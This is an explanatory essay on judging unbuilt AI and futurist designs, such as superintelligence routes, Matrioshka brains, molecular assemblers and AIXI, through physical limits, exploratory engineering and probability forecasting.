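# How to judge AI designs that nobody has built: feasibility, speculation and forecasting

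## What an unbuilt AI design is and what can be asked about it

An unbuilt AI design is a proposed artificial intelligence system with no working example. It may be described in an equation, a budget, an engineering sketch or a scenario in a book. Computer scientists and philosophers have written such descriptions since at least the 1960s, and companies and governments now base some of their decisions about AI on the ones they believe. Nobody can run these systems to see whether they work, so anyone judging them has to use indirect means, such as calculation from physical law, mathematical proof, partial prototypes, trend lines and the record of earlier forecasts.

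Most of the designs aim at superintelligence, meaning a system that outperforms large groups of human experts across nearly all cognitive tasks. This definition comes from *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report describes a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that needs perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, since otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem. Programs that excel in only one field, such as the Go player AlphaGo, do not count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term more loosely as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A system could meet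 Bostrom's definition by outdoing every individual human and still lose to a well-organised research field.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide, summarises the five routes to superintelligence named in Bostrom's book. Programmers could create machine intelligence directly, perhaps starting from a modest "seed AI" that improves its own architecture. Whole brain emulation would scan a particular brain in detail and reproduce its functioning in software. Biological enhancement would make people smarter, for instance through genetic engineering. Brain-computer interfaces would connect people to machines. Finally, networks and organizations might become far more intelligent as wholes than any of their members.

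Others have proposed more particular systems:

- Computers powered by a whole star would draw their energy from a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of solar collectors around it.
- AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an optimal general agent, is something no computer can run exactly.
- The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber described in 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the rewrite was an improvement.
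- Collectives of AI agents, organised as automated corporations or as markets, might solve problems that defeat every single agent in them.

### How much of the design exists

These proposals vary widely in how much detail anyone has worked out. Some are little more than a name. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, for example, Bostrom sketches a "neuromorphic AI" that uses the brain's working principles without copying the brain, and adds that scientists may still have to discover a few of those principles. Other proposals go a little further and list the system's properties. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence, for instance, specifies what the system must achieve but not what its parts are. A reader could use the definition to recognise such a system, but could not check its construction for mistakes because the definition doesn't describe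 one.

AIXI has an equation and explicit assumptions, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it without running anything. Brain emulation has at least the beginnings of a costed plan. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) sorts possible projects by budget, from data catalogues at around $100,000 to an international effort on the human brain at more than $10 billion. People can check a costed plan and find out it was wrong. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that human checking alone would add $7–21 billion to the cost of mapping a mouse brain's wiring. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, the physician Max Schons, who led the brain emulation report, sees a path to the whole map for about $100 million, largely because software can take over the checking and new methods make neurons easier to tell apart.

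A few designs have a partial prototype. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues built a coding agent that edits its own program. They dropped Schmidhuber's demand for proof, which they regard as impossible to meet in practice, and instead tested each new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent and the outer procedure that chose which versions to develop further both stayed fixed. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents made the self-modification procedure itself editable. These systems are good evidence that a program can improve its own tools by trial and error, but hardly evidence about the machine Schmidhuber described, in which proof was central.

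NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* rate a technology's maturity from 1, where scientists have reported basic principles, to 9, where the system has flown a successful mission. At level 2, applications are still speculative, with no experimental proof or detailed analysis behind them. Software must reach level 6 before its engineering feasibility is fully demonstrated. The scale measures evidence, and a design can be complete on paper with almost no evidence that anyone could build it. AIXI, for example, is specified about as precisely as a design can be, but it would stay near the bottom of the scale indefinitely.

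### Four questions that debates run together

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued that a large population of superhuman AI agents would likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, splits this argument into two questions. The first is how capable the agents become, which researchers have studied a fair amount. The second is how hard the spacecraft and the nanotechnology are to develop, and Epoch AI finds almost nobody working out an answer with explicit assumptions about the AI.

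The split can go further. Any unbuilt design raises at least four separate questions:

1. Is it consistent with the known laws of nature? This is physical feasibility, and it does not depend on whether anyone knows how to build the thing.
2. Is there a procedure that would produce it, even at absurd expense?
3. Can people build it with means within their reach? Engineering feasibility requires a known route from present technology to the system, with known components and costs.
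4. Will somebody build it by a given date?

The fourth question involves money, politics and motivation, which physics does not cover. Eric Drexler, the engineer behind the best-known proposals for molecular nanotechnology, made this separation explicit. A passage quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler* describes the aim as exploring "the timeless implications of known physical law" and sets aside the time-bound consequences of human actions. Critics can make the same separation. *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* grants that Drexler's designs do not obviously break physical laws but still finds difficulties in them.

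The answers can differ widely for a single proposal, such as brain emulation. It looks physically possible, because brains are made of ordinary matter and a computer could in principle simulate one if all physical processes are computable. Most scientists accept that assumption, though the physicist Roger Penrose disputes it. In outline, the procedure is to preserve the brain, slice it, image the slices, extract the wiring, add models of each type of neuron, and run the result. Bostrom thought this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough. The physicist Richard Jones disagrees, and argues that an emulation would have to go down to the level of molecules, which would make the project infeasible.

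The means to emulate a brain are not within reach, or at least not yet. Nobody has recorded the activity of any organism's whole brain at the level of single cells. The best recordings of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, cover roughly half of them for a few minutes. Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for a human emulation, provided an insect-sized one succeeds first, and then allows for another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists now expect it to happen eventually, but that expectation is very little help in deciding between 2045 and 2095.

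AIXI is nearly the opposite case. A procedure is available, in the sense that programmers know how to write programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. But in an article in The Conversation, Bostrom judges that a superintelligent version would need a physically impossible amount of computing power. Whether anyone knows how to build a design is therefore a separate question from whether physics permits it.

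### Why ordinary testing fails

Engineers normally settle arguments about a machine by building and measuring it, which they cannot do with an unbuilt design. They can check the design's calculations, and one error may be enough to rule it out, but error-free calculations do not establish that the machine would work. Phoenix, an advocate of Drexler's programme, accepts this in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology* and argues that scientists should look for specific errors and, if they find none, admit that they do not know. Phoenix also calls it unscientific to declare a design unworkable without naming the error. This rule is reasonable for designs that consist of calculations from known physics, but it is much too generous to designs that consist of a name and some desirable properties, because they contain no calculations in which a critic could find an error.

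There is no sample of past superintelligence projects from which to estimate how a new one would turn out. An insurer can estimate how likely a young driver is to crash by looking at the records of many other young drivers. People forecasting superintelligence use substitutes, such as earlier technologies or the growth of biological populations, and their answers depend heavily on which substitute they pick.

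The missing feedback is easier to overlook. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a year has hundreds of results to check for a habit of exaggerating. A survey of leading AI researchers that Bostrom cited in 2014 put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050 at 50%. If it doesn't arrive sooner, the respondents may wait until the middle of the century for a single result. Expertise in AI does not make up for this, since it comes from building and testing systems that exist.

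### Four pathways, one with data

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways AI might get from human level to superintelligence, and the lack of past cases affects some of them more than others.

The first is scaling, which means using more computing power, larger models and more data. Forecasters have a decade or more of measurements for it. The report estimates that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. Their product is 11.25, which the DeepMind researchers round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

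The second pathway is a paradigm shift, in which a new architecture or training method would replace today's practice of training large neural networks on huge datasets. The researchers mention analog computing and brain-like hardware as candidates. But they consider true paradigm shifts close to impossible to predict, and they call forecasts about what comes after one "quite vacuous".

On the third pathway, superintelligence emerges from a collective of agents, none of which needs to be superintelligent itself. Human organisations gain from both parallel work and specialisation. Present AI collectives often gain only from parallel work, and it is an open question whether a group of near-identical models can achieve much more.

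The fourth is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It could work through better code and chip designs, better training data, or a division of labour that frees resources for further growth. Growth might become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with capability, so that the curve would reach infinity in finite time if nothing interfered. It might also slow to a stop early. The report does not rule out either outcome, or anything in between.

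Scaling is the only one of the four pathways for which forecasters can fit models to past data, as the DeepMind researchers point out. This reflects which records are available and doesn't make scaling the most likely route. Even for scaling, the records are much better for inputs than for the resulting abilities. Computing power has grown fairly steadily, but its effect on abilities is hard to predict, according to the report. The pathways can also operate at the same time and reinforce one another. A forecast that only extends the scaling curve may therefore be too slow if the other pathways contribute, or too fast if money, energy or data run short. The researchers hope that early measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research will eventually support similar curves for recursive improvement.

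### What a forecast is and how to score one

When nobody can test a design, an honest answer to the fourth question is a probability forecast, which gives a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) for how likely a stated event is to happen by a stated date. An invented example introduces the basic vocabulary.

Suppose companies have announced 100 new AI chips and 20 of them went on sale by the promised date. The base rate, or how often such events have happened before, is then 20%. Ten companies now announce new chips. Ana knows nothing about them and gives each a 20% chance of arriving on time. Ben and Cora study the plans and pick the same four chips as promising, but Cora is much more confident in that judgment. Two chips arrive on time, both from the promising four.

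| Forecaster | Probability for each of the four promising chips | Probability for each of the other six | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Cora | 90% | 10% | 0.17 |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Ana's 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 for a chip that arrived on time and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 for one that did not. Two of the ten chips arrived on time, so her average score is 0.16. Forecasting 50% every time would score 0.25.

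Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Ana is calibrated here because two of the ten chips, or 20%, arrived. Ben is also calibrated on the promising chips, half of which arrived, and Ben's score is better because Ben told promising chips apart from hopeless ones. Cora did too, but events that Cora called 90% likely happened only half the time. That overconfidence left Cora slightly behind Ana, who had only used the base rate.

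The exercise needed a hundred old cases and ten new ones with known outcomes. For superintelligence, the old cases depend on the reference class, the set of past events that a forecaster chooses as comparable. Large software projects would give a different base rate from technologies that experts once declared feasible. There is only one new case. A person who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 will score 0.81 if it arrives and 0.01 if it does not, and no one could tell from either score whether 10% was a sensible forecast.

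## What calculation from physical law can and cannot settle

Calculation is the easiest way to examine a machine that nobody can build yet. Energy conservation applies to every machine, whatever its parts, so a short calculation can sometimes rule out a design or set an upper limit on what it could do. Four physical limits matter most for computers, and Genewein and colleagues list all four among the constraints that would apply even to a superintelligence.

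| Limit | Formula | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer: heat released for each erased bit | at least kT ln 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, roughly room temperature |
| Bremermann: bits that a mass m can process per second | at most mc²/h | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ per kilogram |
| Bekenstein: bits that fit in a sphere of radius R containing energy E | at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) | 2.6 × 10⁴³ per kilogram and metre of radius |
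| Light speed: time a signal needs to cover a distance d | at least d/c | 3.3 nanoseconds per metre |

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature in kelvins, c is the speed of light, h is Planck's constant, and ħ is h divided by 2π.

Landauer's limit comes from thermodynamics. A memory cell that might contain 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves only one. Total entropy, which grows with the number of states a system might be in, cannot fall, so the entropy that leaves the cell must go elsewhere as heat. The limit is lower for a colder machine. At 3 K, about the temperature of empty space, each erasure must release only a hundredth as much heat as in a warm room.

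Bremermann's limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with energy E can pass through at most 2E/h clearly distinct states per second. Anders Sandberg used this theorem in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (1999), a review of the largest computers that known physics allows. Bremermann's older formula differs only by a factor of two if all the machine's mass counts as usable energy.

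The Bekenstein bound also rests on quantum mechanics, because a region of limited size and energy has only so many distinguishable states. A proton could hold 44 bits at most. The bound is far too loose to matter for anything made of ordinary molecules. A litre of diamond could hold about 6 × 10⁴² bits under the formula, while the densest molecular memory in Sandberg's review, designed by Drexler, would hold about 5 × 10²⁴ bits in the same volume. Only through chemistry and engineering can we work out where a real memory would fall within that gap of eighteen orders of magnitude.

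Whether the light-speed delay matters depends on how fast the machine's parts work. A signal takes very roughly as long to cross the human brain as a neuron takes to fire and recover. In a later post on aleph.se, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg calculated that a signal would take 0.04 seconds to cross a planet-sized computer. So the computer could act as a single unit only about 25 times a second, however fast its components were.

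### A computer around a star

The Matrioshka brain, which Robert Bradbury described in *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), is a good design to apply these limits to. It consists of shells of computing machinery around a star, nested like the Russian dolls it is named after. The innermost shell runs on starlight, and each further shell runs at a lower temperature on the waste heat of the one inside it.

A single shell is enough for a first estimate. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Suppose the shell catches all of it, spends it on erasing bits, and gets rid of the heat at 300 K. Each erasure costs at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the shell can erase at most

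3.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second.

The temperature also determines the shell's size. A perfectly black surface at 300 K radiates 459 watts per square metre, by the Stefan–Boltzmann law (σT⁴, with σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸). To lose heat as fast as the Sun supplies it, the shell needs an outer surface of 8.3 × 10²³ square metres. A sphere of that area has a radius of 2.6 × 10¹¹ metres, or 1.7 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. A signal travelling at the speed of light would take almost half an hour to cross it.

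A colder shell would raise the ceiling, but it would have to be much larger. At 30 K each erasure takes a tenth as much energy, so the ceiling rises tenfold. But the heat radiated per square metre falls with the fourth power of the temperature, so the shell needs ten thousand times the area and has to be a hundred times wider. The crossing time grows to about two days. Nested shells face the same trade-off. They let imperfect collectors reuse heat that they would otherwise waste, but the ceiling still depends on the temperature at which the outermost shell radiates its heat.

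Sandberg designed a similar machine called Uranos, a swarm of structures orbiting the Sun at the Earth's distance. They would run at about 395 K, convert 30% of the sunlight into usable power, and wait 660 seconds on average for a message from another part of the swarm. Sandberg calculates that the swarm could perform 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ erasures per second. That figure assumes 3 × 10²⁵ watts of usable power, but 30% of the Sun's output is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ watts, so the corrected total is about four times higher. The error doesn't undermine the argument, and an outsider can find it with a calculator. Few other methods of judging unbuilt machines make mistakes so easy to check.

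A limit like this can rule out some designs. Suppose a machine searches for a 256-bit key by trying every possibility, erasing at least one bit per attempt. There are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. At 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ attempts per second, a computer using the Sun's entire power output would need about two trillion times the age of the universe. No improvement in chips would make this design feasible. The designer would need a method that avoids most of the attempts or one that avoids the erasures.

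### What the limits leave open

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computer can in principle avoid. Adding two numbers, for example, loses no information if the machine keeps one of them, because it can recover the other by subtraction. Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, showed that any computation can be made reversible in this way with modestly more time and memory. Sandberg still expects a large reversible machine to use some energy. Correcting an error means mapping several wrong states onto one right state, which is an erasure, and a machine cannot always undo steps that take in information from a disorderly outside world. Nobody knows how many useful steps a machine could take for each bit it erased, so the figure of 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ is a firm limit on erasures but hardly limits how much the machine could compute.

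Heat and materials usually limit a design long before the fundamental limits do. A ball of computing matter produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so it overheats if it grows too large. In the aleph.se post, Sandberg assumed that the ball runs at 3,600 K, about the temperature at which molecular matter melts, and cools only by radiating heat. If it produced 100 watts per cubic centimetre, in the range of modern processors, its radius could be at most 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, the maximum would be two kilometres. For a design based on quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons, it would be 470 metres. Running those circuits at 3% of full speed would cut the heat a thousandfold and raise the maximum radius to 470 kilometres, and the larger, slower machine would do some 30 million times as much computing in total.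 Coolant pipes also help, but they take up room and lengthen the signal paths. Sandberg concluded that a Jupiter-sized computer would be very hard to build and an asteroid-sized one far easier.

Calculating how powerful a machine would be does not show whether its builders could obtain the materials. One of the machines in Sandberg's 1999 review is a diamond-like ball 9,000 kilometres in radius, close to the size at which diamond would crush itself under its own weight. It needs 1.8 times the Earth's mass in carbon, which the builders would have to extract from the cores of giant planets or from a star. In *Matrioshka Brain* (2017), four physics undergraduates, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues, calculated that Bradbury's shells could generate 9 × 10¹⁸ times the power of the leading supercomputer of the day. They also found that building the shells would take more resources than humanity has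 available.

The largest gap is software. Sandberg deliberately set it aside and warned that limits on learning, problem complexity and software reliability might be worse barriers than physics. Even a star-sized computer would be of little use with a poor program. Genewein and colleagues add mathematical limits, such as problems that no program can solve, and practical limits. Their practical limits are that measurements have finite precision, moving matter takes time, and an experiment on a living body or an economy takes as long as the body or economy takes to respond, unless somebody can simulate it accurately.

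They concede that even this longer list does not easily show whether a superintelligence could do any particular thing, such as cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times. To rule out one of these using a limit on computation, a critic would have to prove that the task requires more operations than the limit allows. No such proof exists for curing ageing.

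### Designing what nobody can make yet

Drexler proposes describing a particular machine that the laws of physics allow, rather than asking what they forbid, and calls this exploratory engineering. Exploratory engineers drop the usual requirement that existing tools can make the machine. They keep the rest of the discipline of engineering, and calculate from established physics how strong, fast, hot or accurate the machine would be.

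The danger is that nobody can test the result. Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems* addresses this with wide safety margins. Manufacturers trim margins to save money, but an exploratory engineer has nothing to sell, and so can assume the worst plausible value for every uncertain quantity and accept a clumsy machine. If that machine still does the job on paper, a moderate error in the physics won't overturn the conclusion, and real engineers will presumably do better. The conclusion is therefore that at least this much is possible. Drexler intentionally did not have it predict when the machine would be built.

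Drexler's model for the method is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published a theory of space rockets in 1903. A rocket gains speed by throwing mass backwards, and it must also accelerate the fuel that it has yet to burn. Adding up the effect over the whole burn gives the rocket equation:

Δv = vₑ ln(m₀/m₁), or equivalently m₀/m₁ = e^(Δv/vₑ)

where Δv is the speed the rocket gains, vₑ the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at launch and m₁ its mass once the fuel has gone. Reaching a low orbit around the Earth takes a Δv of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance on the way up.

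| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio m₀/m₁ | What is left of each tonne at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 km/s (liquid hydrogen and oxygen) | 8.5 | 118 kg |
| 1 km/s (roughly gunpowder) | 12,000 | 83 g |

The mass in the last column has to cover the tanks, the engines and the cargo. Engineers can work with 118 kilograms, though the margin is tight, and dropping empty tanks on the way makes it easier. 83 grams is far too little. According to Epoch AI, Tsiolkovsky could tell in 1903, 41 years before any rocket reached space, that liquid fuels would work for space travel and gunpowder would not.

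This is a strong example of exploratory engineering, but it worked for reasons that do not hold everywhere. The equation follows from Newton's mechanics without guesswork. The one number it needs, the exhaust speed, depends on the energy in the fuel, which chemists could already measure. The results for the two fuels also differ so much that a 20% error in the inputs would not have changed the conclusion. But the equation did not show how to build pumps, guide a rocket or keep a nozzle from melting, and engineers spent decades on those problems. Nobody could have used it to predict the 1944 date either, or that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957.

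Arthur C. Clarke's proposal for communications satellites is a similar case. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator orbits once a day, so it appears stationary from the ground, and three of them can relay signals to nearly the whole world. Epoch AI counts Clarke as about 19 years early. He pictured crewed space stations supplied by rocket, but the satellites eventually used were small and uncrewed. Clarke correctly derived the orbit from physics, but he assumed the stations would have crews because of the electronics of 1945.

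Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg considered a far larger project, self-replicating interstellar probes. Each probe would land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local material and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. They took a probe design from the 1980s and a procedure for taking planets apart, and worked through the physics. According to Epoch AI, they argued that humanity could within decades be able to launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. The energy and speeds in this argument can be checked in the same way as Tsiolkovsky's. The replicating probe is harder to check, because nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw rock. "Within decades" is also a claim about people and budgets, and the rocket equation is no precedent for deriving such a claim from physics.

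### The dispute over molecular assemblers

Drexler's main application of the method has been disputed for decades. *Engines of Creation* (1986) described assemblers, devices that would build things by guiding reactive molecules into place with atomic precision. The ribosome in living cells is a precedent, since it assembles proteins one amino acid at a time from genetic instructions. Drexler's machines would do something similar with stiff, diamond-like parts. Factories full of them could make large products, including more factories.

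The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, the cage-shaped molecules of carbon. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley raised two objections. An assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom in a reaction, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would not all fit (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms would also tend to bond to the fingers and not come off (the "sticky fingers" problem). Drexler and Smalley then debated the objections in letters, which Baum presented in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), a feature in *Chemical & Engineering News*.

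Drexler replied that no proposal of his had such fingers. An assembler would hold whole reactive molecules, as enzymes do, and bonds to neighbouring atoms would keep each atom inside them in place. Smalley objected that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant some enzyme-like chemistry without water, Smalley said, then chemists had been missing a vast field for centuries, and he asked Drexler to describe it.

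Drexler answered that the factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together, so that reactions happened only where the arms allowed them, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that with well-chosen molecules, each arm could perform around a million steps per second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together does produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions and an arm controls only a few of them. He wrote that the reactions that would work this way might make up "a very, very short list".

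Both men agreed that machines can do precise chemistry, because cells do it. They disagreed mainly about how many useful reactions will run reliably when position is nearly all that the machine controls. That is a narrower question than the one the magazine had posed, whether assemblers are physically possible.

Calculation can settle how stiff an arm must be to position a molecule at a chosen bonding site. Heat makes any arm tremble, and the typical displacement of its tip is √(kT/s), where s is the arm's stiffness. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre trembles by about 0.02 nanometres, an eighth of the distance between two carbon atoms in diamond, which is steady enough to choose a bonding site. An arm a hundred times softer trembles by 0.2 nanometres and would often hit the wrong atom. Predicting what the molecule will do on contact requires detailed quantum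 chemistry and experiment for each reaction. A safety margin, such as making a beam twice as thick as necessary, is not much help when a reaction yields the wrong product.

Smalley and Drexler both closed with weak arguments. Smalley took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, but nobody had a working strategy for Tsiolkovsky's rockets in 1903 either, and they proved possible. Drexler said that the analysis in *Nanosystems* had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but that counts for less because few scientists had scrutinised it. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham whose work involves moving atoms, wrote in the comments on *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that only a small minority of physicists had taken the trouble to read the book.

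Richard Jones, who wrote that post, was another of the few. Jones accepts that molecule-sized machines are possible but doubts Drexler's way of making them. In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones argued that mechanical engineering does not shrink well. At the nanometre scale, water is effectively as thick as treacle, surfaces stick to whatever touches them, and molecules batter every part from all sides. Cells exploit these conditions, using the battering to move molecules around and the stickiness to fold them into shape. Rigid gears and bearings would constantly have to work against the same forces. Jones judged Drexler's approach the least likely of those available to deliver results.

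Jones also complained that many vital components in *Nanosystems* were "black boxes", with a stated function but no worked-out mechanism, and that even supporters disagreed about how to get from present tools to the first assembler. Around 2005, Moriarty added that no laboratory had yet demonstrated any of the book's mechanosynthetic steps, the reactions that a machine would drive by positioning molecules. These criticisms are better targeted than Smalley's because they concern the missing route to an assembler, where the evidence was thinnest, rather than physical feasibility.

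Drexler had asked for an independent scientific review, and the US National Research Council provided one in 2006 as part of *A Matter of Size*, its assessment of the government's nanotechnology programme. The committee concluded that nobody could yet predict with confidence which reactions assemblers could carry out, how fast or efficiently they would run, how many errors they would make, or which path towards building them would be best. It did not declare assemblers impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could be linked to the theory. This seems about right for a design that consisted of calculations with some of the chemistry missing.

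Experimenters have made some progress since then. In 2008, Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues used the tip of an atomic force microscope to swap single tin and silicon atoms on a surface at room temperature. This is chemistry by position, but it is simple and very slow. Nobody has built an assembler, let alone a factory of them. The soft, watery approach that Jones preferred has done much better. Particles of fat carry the active ingredient of mRNA vaccines into cells, and biochemists now design new proteins on computers. Jones's post quotes a forecast from the early 2000s by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that promoted Drexler's ideas, that a working fabricator within a decade was plausible. Jones called that highly implausible, and more than twenty years later nobody has built one.

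In *My Critique Of Drexler*, the economist Robin Hanson accepts that physical law permits the technology described in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, and he thinks little in the book is likely to be badly wrong. But even if every calculation were correct, he argues, the conclusions would fit equally well with steady progress over several centuries, or with much slower progress over millennia. In the later book *Radical Abundance*, Drexler nevertheless wrote as though the technology would arrive suddenly and perhaps soon. Hanson could find no argument for this beyond the fact that a mature version could do many things quickly. That fact doesn't imply a sudden arrival, just as the ability of jet aircraft to circle the world in a day or two doesn't imply that the first country with any industry could have conquered it.

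Hanson guessed that the world had covered 10–30% of the distance in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, which would leave one to three centuries. (At a constant pace, it would leave about 60 to 240 years.) This guess also does not follow from physical law. It depends on how one measures distance towards a machine that nobody has fully designed, and on the pace staying the same. One reader replied that the guess might be fair if human minds did all the work, but that advanced machine intelligence could speed things up a good deal.

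### Putting AI into the calculation

In July 2026, Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate how long AI workers would need to develop a particular technology, or what resources they would use. The analyst first picks a technology, such as the self-replicating probe, and defines it concretely. The analyst then states explicit assumptions about the AI. These might be that AI systems can replace any remote worker and that each runs on a single H100, a common AI chip, or they might specify how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machinery they can control. Finally, the analyst estimates the time or resources needed under those assumptions. Repeating the exercise with different assumptions shows which of them the answer depends on.

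A hypothetical example shows why that is worth doing. Suppose a technology would take human researchers 30 years: 24 for thinking and design, and 6 waiting for experiments that nobody can speed up. AI workers who think a hundred times faster would finish the thinking and design in about three months, but the whole project would still take more than six years. Making them a thousand times faster would save less than three months more. If the experiments took only 6 months, the hundredfold speed-up would finish the project in about nine months. Arguments about AI usually concern the speed of thought, but in this example waiting for experiments takes up most of the AI workers' project time.

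Epoch AI knows of one public study along these lines. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and found that the system could double in size on a scale of weeks. If each doubling took three weeks, it would grow a thousandfold in about seven months. Solar power suits this method because panels exist and engineers know what goes into them, so an analyst can add up the energy, material and labour required. The same calculation for a molecular assembler would be incomplete because the chemistry is unknown. The larger unknown in Binder's study is the robot labour, which it assumes.

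Epoch AI then answers three objections. One is that people have already done this, to which it replies that most of them did something else. Some estimated the effect of AI on economic output, which is little help in predicting when a particular technology will arrive. Others pointed to fruit flies, whose populations can double in days. This proves that physical things can multiply fast, but leaves open whether factories can do the same.

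Another objection is that the future is too uncertain, and that exploratory engineering is "the trick that never works". Epoch AI answers with Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, but admits that it chose these examples to make its point and that a full list of failed attempts might look much less favourable. Two successes from an unknown number of attempts refute "never", but they don't give a success rate. Epoch AI also argues that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than saying when it will exist. That is true of Tsiolkovsky's work, but it is less of a defence for the proposal itself, because the last step can involve estimating the number of years until a technology exists, which Drexler's method deliberately left out.

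The remaining objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI makes the good point that an analyst can instead model something weaker, such as a billion AIs that each match the best human experts. If they could develop molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs with the same equipment surely could too. But if the expert-level AIs failed, a superintelligence might still succeed by a route that no human expert would think of, unless the obstacle was one of the physical limits.

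## Designs defined in mathematics that no computer can run

Physical limits apply to every machine, but they do not show how well a particular machine would reason. Proving anything about that requires an exact definition of the machine, and AIXI has had one for more than twenty years. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, starts from the observation that unlimited computing power would not solve AI by itself. With it, a computer could trivially play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but we still could not build a robot that survives in nature, because nobody has precisely stated that problem, which Hutter attempts to do with AIXI.

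### AIXI's equation

In each cycle, AIXI performs an action and then receives an observation and a numerical reward from its environment. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible before a chosen final cycle, called the horizon. At the start it has no information about the environment. Hutter assumes only that some computer program could generate the environment's responses, possibly using random numbers.

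The next action is the first step of whichever plan p gives the largest value of

Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

where the sum runs over every program q that fits all the observations and rewards so far.

Each q is a candidate for the environment. It takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. AIXI learns only by dropping q from the sum when the agent observes something that q would not have output.

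The factor 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of program q, where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of its weight. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced this weighting in the 1960s for predicting sequences, as an exact form of the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

V(p, q) is the total reward that plan p would collect between now and the horizon if q were the true environment.

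Suppose that only two programs still fit AIXI's observations, and that AIXI can press a left or a right button. The left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. The right button gives 0 under the first program, which is 3 bits long, and 3 under the second, which is 5 bits long. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter one has a probability of 80%. If only one press remains, AIXI presses left, because the right button would give an average reward of 0.6. If ten presses remain, AIXI tries the right button first, because that reveals which program is true and lets it use the better button from then on. This plan gives a total reward of 9 with a probability of 80% and 30 with a probability of 20%, or 13.2 on average, compared with 10 for pressing left every time.

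Many learning programs explore because a programmer added a bonus for novelty, but AIXI explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. Its behavior also depends heavily on the horizon, meaning how far ahead it counts rewards, which Hutter calls the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

### What the theorems prove

The strongest results are about prediction. Solomonoff proved that a predictor using these weights approaches the true probabilities of any sequence that a program could generate. For a sequence of bits, its expected squared errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes those probabilities, plus a constant. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 350 plus the constant, even if the predictor runs forever.

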